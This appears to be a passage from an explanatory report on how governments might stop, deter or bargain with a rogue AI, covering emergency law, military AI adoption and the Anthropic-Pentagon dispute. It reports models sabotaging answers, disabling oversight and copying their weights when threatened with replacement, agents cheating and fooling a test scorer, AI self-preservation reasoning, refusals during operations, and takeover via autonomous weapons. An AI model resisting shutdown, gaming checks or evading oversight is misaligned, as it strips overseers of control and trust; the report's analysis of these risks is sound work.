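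The military advantage of the strike depends largely on how many copies of the AI there are. If all of them run in this one building, destroying it could end the attacks, which might justify a serious loss to civilians. If there are copies at a dozen other sites, the strike may gain only a few hours, and the same loss could be excessive. The law has no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian loss, and it judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time.

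Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a method that harms fewer civilians. The victim state might cut the building's fibre links or give the host time to move emergency calls to another site. A cyber operation against the servers would kill fewer people than a bomb, but its legal status is less clear. Some rules that protect civilians apply only to "attacks", and the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), a report from a conference on cyber conflict, describes continuing disagreement about when a cyber operation is serious enough to count as one.

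*Necessity defence*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that necessity excuses a breach of the law of armed conflict only where a rule explicitly allows it, because states wrote that law for emergencies. On this view, even an AI that threatened humanity's survival would not entitle a government to break a rule that makes no such exception.

### Who could order a shutdown at home?

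A state does not need authorization under the UN Charter to act within its own territory, but its officials still need legal authority. In the United States, the best-tested way to get it is from a judge. Police can seize computers with a warrant, and the FBI has obtained court orders to delete malware remotely from private machines. In 2021 it did this on hundreds of mail servers, and in 2024 on routers that Chinese hackers had taken over. Those cases involved known malware that could not resist removal, but the same procedure could apply to a known copy of a rogue AI.

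The president has no general power to close private businesses in an emergency. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised it. A president would therefore look for a statute, and the most likely ones fit poorly:

- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency. For wire communications, it requires a war or the threat of one. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and it is uncertain whether an attack by an AI would count as a threat of war.
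- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats that come largely from abroad, and lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It would be of little use against an American model in an American building.
- The Federal Power Act allows emergency orders to electricity companies, but their purpose has to be protecting or restoring the grid.

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which a president can invoke when obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law by ordinary means. A company that barricaded its data centre against a court order might meet that description. An AI that kept the police out with security robots would be a new kind of obstruction, and nobody can be sure how a court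 would treat it.

Britain has one broad statute instead. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, communications or the supply of money. The government can then make regulations to confiscate or destroy property, prohibit activities or allow the deployment of troops. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. If the hospital case had happened in Britain, it would have fit this law much better than it fits any of the American ones. But these powers are also largely untested, since ministers did not use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

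### Who is in charge in the United States?

No single American body is known to have the job of stopping a rogue AI. The closest is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

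The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's representative, is to build a system for AI companies to report incidents, and the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. In their first case, which was minor, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

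The task force is also expected to consider how the government could respond better using its existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Because those authorities have gaps, it may find that it can coordinate agencies but not order a shutdown. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise investigations and prosecutions involving AI. Its stated concern is misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That does not cover an AI that nobody is directing.

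Companies still do much of the monitoring. They have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). These arrangements might help officials learn of an incident sooner, but they do not specify who may cut the power if a company refuses to.

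### Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal

The best-known call for military force in this field concerns prevention. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* magazine that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wrote that states should track every GPU sold and, if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". "Rogue" here describes a data centre that breaks the ban. The AI inside might be entirely under its developer's control, or might not exist yet.

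Many readers were appalled, chiefly because of the danger of nuclear war. Yudkowsky had written that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some critics thought he was calling for nuclear strikes, and others feared he would encourage individuals to attack AI researchers. His conclusion also depends on his estimate of the danger from AI. Risking nuclear war to delay one data centre is much harder to justify for someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 1% chance of causing extinction.

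Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that states should be ready to carry out a conventional strike even if the target country had nuclear weapons and might retaliate. He rejected violence by individuals as both wrong and useless, since it would not stop AI development worldwide. He saw force by states to uphold a treaty as different, because it would be predictable and any country could avoid it by not building the data centre. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and said he had chosen to be open about this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, again treats a strike as a last resort after diplomacy has failed.

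These replies deal well with the charge that he was encouraging lawless violence. A public rule that bound the United States as much as China would also be more legitimate than the secret sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But the proposal has a legal gap, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Members could consent in advance to action on their own territory, much as African Union states have accepted the Union's right to intervene against genocide. A country that stayed out would not have consented, and building a data centre is not an armed attack, so bombing the centre would breach Article 2(4) unless the Security Council had authorised it. Yudkowsky could answer that human survival matters more than the Charter, but that is a moral argument, and it would persuade only those who already share his view of the danger.

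### False alarms and pretexts

A government that uses force against an AI might have honestly misjudged the danger, or it might have known the danger was exaggerated and wanted an excuse to attack. Outsiders may be unable to tell which, even years later. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and people still argue about how far the two countries' leaders believed the claim. Evidence about a rogue AI would be at least as hard for the public to check, since it would mostly be secret logs, some of which the AI might have falsified.

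A government could be strongly tempted to invent a threat because the target is valuable. It could bomb a foreign rival's leading AI project and claim the attack was a rescue. At home, it could seize the weights of a company that had refused to work with its armed forces, or use the emergency to shut down opponents' networks and even prepare a coup.

*Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) proposes a shutdown power that takes account of this danger. The government could use it only against an imminent, independently verified existential threat with no safer alternative. Congress would define the triggers in advance. An independent authority would quickly approve each order, which courts and Congress would then have to review and which would expire automatically. Orders would have to be narrow and protect essential services. Data centre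 operators would have to be able to turn off their own generators when they received a lawful order. The government could also cut off dangerous AI operations abroad from American networks, but it would be banned from using this power for censorship.

The proposal's limits would make abuse harder, but they would also exclude the hospital case, because dozens of deaths are not an existential threat. Officials would still need warrants or some other power for the most likely incidents. The proposal also does not specify who would verify the threat. The developer's staff know the system best but may be reluctant to admit a failure, while intelligence agencies answer to the president, whose order they would be checking.

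A law could require less evidence for actions that are easier to reverse. Disconnecting a building for a day might need only a credible report and a judge's approval, while destroying hardware would need confirmation from outside experts. This would reduce the harm from a false alarm, though even a day's disconnection could kill someone if an ambulance service depended on the building.

Pretexts require a different safeguard, which is to keep the government from benefiting from an emergency it declares. A court could take custody of any weights officials seized and bar the government from running them except for the investigation. The order would be hard to enforce because officials could secretly copy the weights before handing them over.

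## Could a rogue AI be deterred or bargained with?

States settle most of their disputes without war, by deterring each other or making a deal. If a government could do the same with a rogue AI, it might avoid the dangers of a strike or a worldwide shutdown. Deterrence usually means threatening to make an opponent worse off if it attacks. The opponent has to perceive the threat, value something it could lose, and believe that it will do better by holding back. That last condition isn't met when a hostage-taker expects the police to shoot him whatever he does, so he has no reason to release anyone.

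### Would threats work?

In the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that deterrence would make sense against a powerful, self-preserving AI outside human control. They argue that such an AI is unlikely to share the incentives on which deterrence relies. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

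This argument is incomplete, because an AI that tries to preserve itself must have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down or given a different goal, since either would stop it from achieving the one it has. A threat to destroy the AI should therefore matter to it.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, see another problem with deterrence, since the AI would gain nothing by holding back. Under current law a developer owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, and the authorities would help if the AI resisted. A misaligned AI can expect to be deleted or retrained whether or not it has harmed anyone, so threatening to destroy it for attacking adds no deterrent. To change its behaviour, a government would also have to promise to spare it if it did not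 attack, and the AI would have to believe the promise.

Copying weakens the threat further. If all the copies pursue the same goal, destroying a few barely hinders it, and a government cannot credibly threaten to destroy copies it cannot find. An AI might also finish an attack before officials had agreed on what to threaten. They could announce a threat in advance, but they might not know what the AI valued and would then have to guess what to threaten or offer. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted to understand the rogue agents' motives.

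A government could instead try to convince an AI that an attack would fail. This requires less knowledge of the AI's aims, and the hardened robots and power plants that Gruetzemacher proposes might help. But the AI would need to know about the defences, and Generous and colleagues want more secrecy. They object that developers train AI on the methods used to detect malicious behaviour, and compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A government would have to reveal enough to discourage an AI without showing it how to get past the defences. Generous and colleagues also recommend studying rogue AI on a computer with no outside connections, and preparing teams and resources for an escape. Both measures would be useful even if deterrence failed.

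### Why enemies fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, and sometimes neither can credibly promise to keep to a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because a much weaker AI would pose little threat and a much stronger one would have little to fear from a fight.

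An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose an AI and humans are in dispute over computing and energy resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AI has a 0.3 chance of winning, and war costs the AI 0.1 and humans 0.2. On average, each side can expect this from a war:

AI: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Humans: 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The AI should accept any deal that gives it more than 0.2. Humans should accept any deal that gives the AI less than 0.5, since that leaves them more than 0.5. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.5 is therefore better for both sides than war. This range is 0.3 wide, which equals the total loss from fighting.

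#### Private information

Now suppose the AI has secretly found a flaw in the humans' defences, which raises its chance of winning to 0.7. War is now worth 0.6 to the AI and only 0.1 to humans, so both would gain from a deal that gave the AI between 0.6 and 0.9. But humans still think its chance is 0.3 and will not offer more than 0.5, so the AI fights. It could tell them it was stronger than they thought, but a weak AI would say the same to get a better deal. If it proved its claim by describing the flaw, humans would fix it.

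Goldstein expects such misjudgements to be unusually common between humans and AI. Test scores measure how well an AI does set tasks, and nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of winning a war. There are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. Humans might also be overconfident if they think of AI as a tool that could never fight them.

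#### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if both sides know each other's strength, a deal can fail because that strength will change. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1, and the AI's chance of winning a war over it is 0.3 today but will later be 0.8. If the AI would lose 0.1 by fighting, war will then be worth 0.7 to it, so it will demand at least 0.7 and leave humans with 0.3 at most. Humans can expect 0.5 from fighting now, after subtracting their own losses, so they do better by attacking before the AI becomes stronger.

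The AI would promise to accept 0.4 permanently, because a war today is worth only 0.2 to it. Humans would also prefer this deal to war, since they would keep 0.6. But once the AI was stronger, nothing would stop it from demanding more. Humans therefore attack, and an AI that foresees this may attack first.

The example assumes that the AI's strength grows quickly. If it grew slowly, the AI could compensate humans by first accepting a very small share for a long time. Goldstein cites Fearon's later finding that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually. But Goldstein fears that AI could improve in sudden jumps, either because larger models gain unexpected abilities or because AI systems speed up AI research.

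Some concessions would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would have little protection if humans later demanded more, and humans who let an AI improve itself would face a similar risk from the AI. Goldstein therefore expects compromise on these issues to be especially hard.

### What Goldstein and Salib propose

Some of Goldstein's remedies address these causes directly. To reduce misjudgements, he recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems make decisions, and war games involving AI. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. These measures would be useful for other reasons too, but governments would have to adopt them while they still controlled the systems.

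Goldstein also wants to make it easier to keep a war limited. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or stop at a river because both sides can recognise the limit and have something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests separating civilian from military AI systems, publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, or even giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but also a secure base.

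Salib and Goldstein concentrate on the problem of promises. They model humans and AI as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

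If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither attacked, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

One apparent solution is a legal right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it well enough that obeying was better for it than fighting. In the model, the AI must get more than 1,000 for obeying. Humans must keep more than 3,000, because otherwise they would do better to leave the AI alone, and then it would attack. If humans have 5,000 to divide, they can give the AI 1,500 and keep 3,500. If they have 3,999, no division works, because giving the AI more than 1,000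 leaves them with less than 3,000. Whether the solution works depends on numbers that nobody knows. Humans would also be tempted to break the promise, since every benefit to the AI comes at their expense.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over certain wrongs, as companies can. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain from each trade, and a court could enforce it. A court could not enforce a contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein argue that many years of trade could be worth more than anything either side would gain by attacking. Courts could also punish an AI that owned property by fining it.

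Trade would change the earlier example too. Suppose future trade with humans is worth 0.4 to the AI and war would end it. Even with a 0.8 chance of winning, the AI would accept peace for at least 0.3 of the disputed resources, because that share plus the 0.4 from trade would match the 0.7 it could expect from war. Humans could keep up to 0.7, which is better than the 0.5 they would get by fighting now. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but the AI might still use its strength to demand more than 0.3.

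The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that even an AI that was better at every task might pay humans to do less valuable work, so that it could spend its own time on more valuable work. Trade could therefore be profitable, but an AI able to overpower humans might prefer to take their resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that law may have little influence over AI systems that powerful.

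### Objections to bargaining

If an AI attacked hospitals and a government gave it computing power in exchange for stopping, other AI systems might learn that threats work. Future models could learn this from news reports in their training data. Salib and Goldstein's proposal largely avoids the problem because AI systems would receive rights in advance and would gain nothing extra by attacking. For the same reason, it offers little help once an AI has attacked. A government might still open talks to gain time for a shutdown, but if it then broke its word, later AI systems would have less reason to trust such offers.

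An AI could also use a truce to copy itself. Salib and Goldstein report that CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, persuaded human players to form alliances and then broke them. This shows that an AI can make agreements it does not keep, but it is weak evidence about other settings because betrayal is a normal way to win Diplomacy. Small contracts limit what humans lose if the AI cheats on one, but an AI could keep every contract for years while it prepared an attack.

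The right to own property would make those preparations easier. An AI with legal rights could openly earn money and rent servers, which Barnett and colleagues' identity checks are meant to prevent. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems might use contracts to gain power, but they expect that where these rights have any effect, the effect will do more good than harm. That depends on whether the AI expects to gain more from continued trade than from a successful attack, and humans could not easily verify what it expects.

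It may also be unclear who could make an agreement on the AI's behalf. Salib and Goldstein treat AI systems as one player, and suggest that copies with identical goals might act as one if they can coordinate. But if each copy had its own goals, a promise by one would not bind the others. Some agents in the July incident never joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they shared a message board with those that did. Humans have a similar problem, since a promise by one US president would not bind China's government, or even the next US president.

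### How have AI systems responded to threats?

Salib and Goldstein describe two studies from around the end of 2024 in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models then introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight and copied what appeared to be their own weights to outside servers. This fits the argument that a threat of shutdown can provoke resistance if the AI gains nothing by accepting shutdown. But the experiments used artificial situations and models that are now old. They were also designed to test whether models would scheme, so they provide little evidence about whether a credible offer would have changed the models' behaviour.

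The July incident provides some newer evidence from real systems, although nobody was trying to deter the agents. They wrongly expected the test's scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Rather than stop cheating, most of those that joined the attack seem to have looked for a way to fool the scorer. A penalty may therefore encourage an AI to hide its behaviour if it thinks it can avoid detection. The agents do not appear to have been trying to survive, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how an AI would respond to a threat to destroy it.

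## How far have armed forces adopted autonomous AI?

Armed forces can safeguard against a rogue AI only if AI does not already run too much of their work. As of December 2026, they use AI widely for office work, for intelligence and for suggesting targets that people then approve. A smaller number of weapons choose their own targets, usually in narrow circumstances. No nuclear power has said it lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It is harder to tell what people do at each step because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) observes, public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack. Governments also tend to announce autonomous systems well before the systems enter service.

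### Office work and software

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial language models. Staff use it mostly for routine work, such as drafting and research.

The department's programmers also use AI to write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect on September 8, 2026, they remain fully accountable for AI-written code. They must treat it as unverified and test it about as rigorously as handwritten code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Each project must also record which models it used. These precautions are sensible because the code may later run in a communications system or a weapon.

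### Intelligence, planning and target recommendation

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. He said Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

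Some of this work comes close to choosing targets. US commands use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine data from satellites, drones and other sources and to mark possible targets. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Claude, running inside Maven, had helped suggest and rank targets for the US war with Iran. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Post, says the Pentagon kept using Claude to support the bombing after blacklisting Anthropic. US commanders said that people made the final decisions but did not publish how long an officer spent on each target.

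More is public about Israel's systems. One, the Gospel, proposes buildings to strike. Another, Lavender, rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A person approved the strikes on either account, but if the officers are right, that approval was often a formality.

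The Pentagon wants AI to do more of the planning as well. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

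### Cyber operations

AI may already act more autonomously in cyber operations than in any other offensive use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work and that people had intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. These figures and the attribution to China come from Anthropic alone, and the hackers may not have belonged to the armed forces.

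Less is public about American operations. The district court's order shows that the terms for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, allowed offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons exempts cyber weapons, so an autonomous hacking tool does not need the senior review that an autonomous drone might need.

### Weapons that select targets

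Weapons that select their own targets are older than modern AI. US warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. Once the crew has put it in automatic mode, it can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without further orders. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. Both weapons respond to a narrow class of target and work without anything like a language model.

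In Ukraine, pilots still fly most attack drones remotely. Some drones can take over for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has marked a target, so the attack can continue if the radio link is jammed. The pilot may then be unable to call it off. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had also used software from the company Swarmer to let small groups of drones coordinate an attack. A former Ukrainian defence minister has since launched an "Army of Robots" initiative, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), though the launch does not show that robots are in use at the front.

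Russia may have gone further with one drone, the V2U. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured drones, so its account of the hardware is probably sound, but it was less able to tell how often Russian units let the drone choose its targets.

The evidence on China comes mostly from parades, patents and purchasing documents. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders and patents showed interest in robot dogs, drone swarms and planning tools that used AI models such as DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish how many of these products existed. Chinese officials say people will keep control of weapons, but outsiders cannot check this.

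The United States has published much more, mainly about its plans. Replicator, a programme that began in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 1, 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command is still a concept, and its commander would need Senate confirmation. But the office preparing for it already exists and can influence what the armed services buy.

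The US Army has published more specific plans. Its October 1 guidance calls for the service to field autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance equipment faster, by fiscal year 2028. Two officials leading Project Agincourt wrote in an October 19 letter that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that they gave no start date for operational testing. Neither the guidance nor the letter shows how many of these machines would choose targets without a person's approval, which carries much more risk than an autonomous function such as steering a supply boat.

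### Nuclear command

Governments have been most cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the United States and China stated that people should keep control over the decision to use them, but the statement was political and had no means of verification. It also did not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack or advise a leader how to respond. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that he wanted AI to help commanders reach decisions faster but never to make them.

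Congress took a similar position in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Britain and France have made comparable commitments to human control, but Russia has not. Even under these commitments, a false warning from an AI system could still mislead the person deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

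### Anthropic and the Department of War

In autumn 2025, while Anthropic was discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told it to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then required such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

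Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop, mainly on practical grounds. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough and proper safeguards did not exist.

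The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called illegal in February, nor autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's two conditions would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The disagreement was largely about whether a supplier could impose them. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was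 a danger and the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic did not give way. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

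#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The government had at first claimed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after delivery, but it later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

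On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority did not think the act required a hostile motive, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. They had two examples to go on. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did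 not matter under the act.

The evidence of refusals is thin. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. For Claude Gov, the ban on the two disputed uses was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. But the majority was partly concerned about future models, which a developer can train to refuse more. That concern applies to every supplier whose models the armed forces cannot fully inspect, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

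OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. Under the contract language it published, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This limit is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon writes its own policy and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. Axios had reported a few days earlier that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

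#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of December 2026, the court did not appear to have ruled on the request.

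In the meantime the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though other federal agencies may still use it. On November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of a report on his CNBC interview. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two refusals in the court record, which the government did not dispute. Michael is also due to build the system through which AI companies report incidents, so Anthropic may have to report its failures to its main opponent in this dispute.

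### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is still Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions and show that it will behave as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also be able to end an engagement or ask an operator for input if it cannot stay within the commander's intentions. Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

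These requirements can delay a weapon, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Congress has mainly asked for information. Its defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and the 2025 act requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A provision in the Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would instead encourage adoption by authorising a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems.

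International declarations on military AI are voluntary. More than 50 states, but not China, have endorsed one that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, and for armed forces to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries attending signed another declaration, but the United States and China did not.

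#### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether to add a treaty specific to them. China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a narrow class of weapons defined by several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armed forces would want such weapons, so banning them would change little.

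The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection could block a decision. It instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations the month before.

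Under the new mandate, the experts are supposed to produce a text rather than only hold more discussions. But any state that opposed a binding treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that plans operations or recommends targets, which armed forces already use far more widely than such weapons. The US Army has until the end of fiscal year 2028, in September, to field its autonomous systems, so some of them may be in service before the experts finish.

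## Why might automated forces make an AI takeover easier?

An AI that tried to take over would eventually face people who could cut its power or bomb its servers. In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Omar Khursheed and Alex Turner argue that most takeover scenarios need a step in which the AI acquires physical force. If a government had already bought weapons that AI could operate, the AI would not have to obtain its own, so a less capable AI could succeed. The US Army's planned autonomous artillery could be such a weapon, depending on how much it decides for itself.

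### The argument for adopting late

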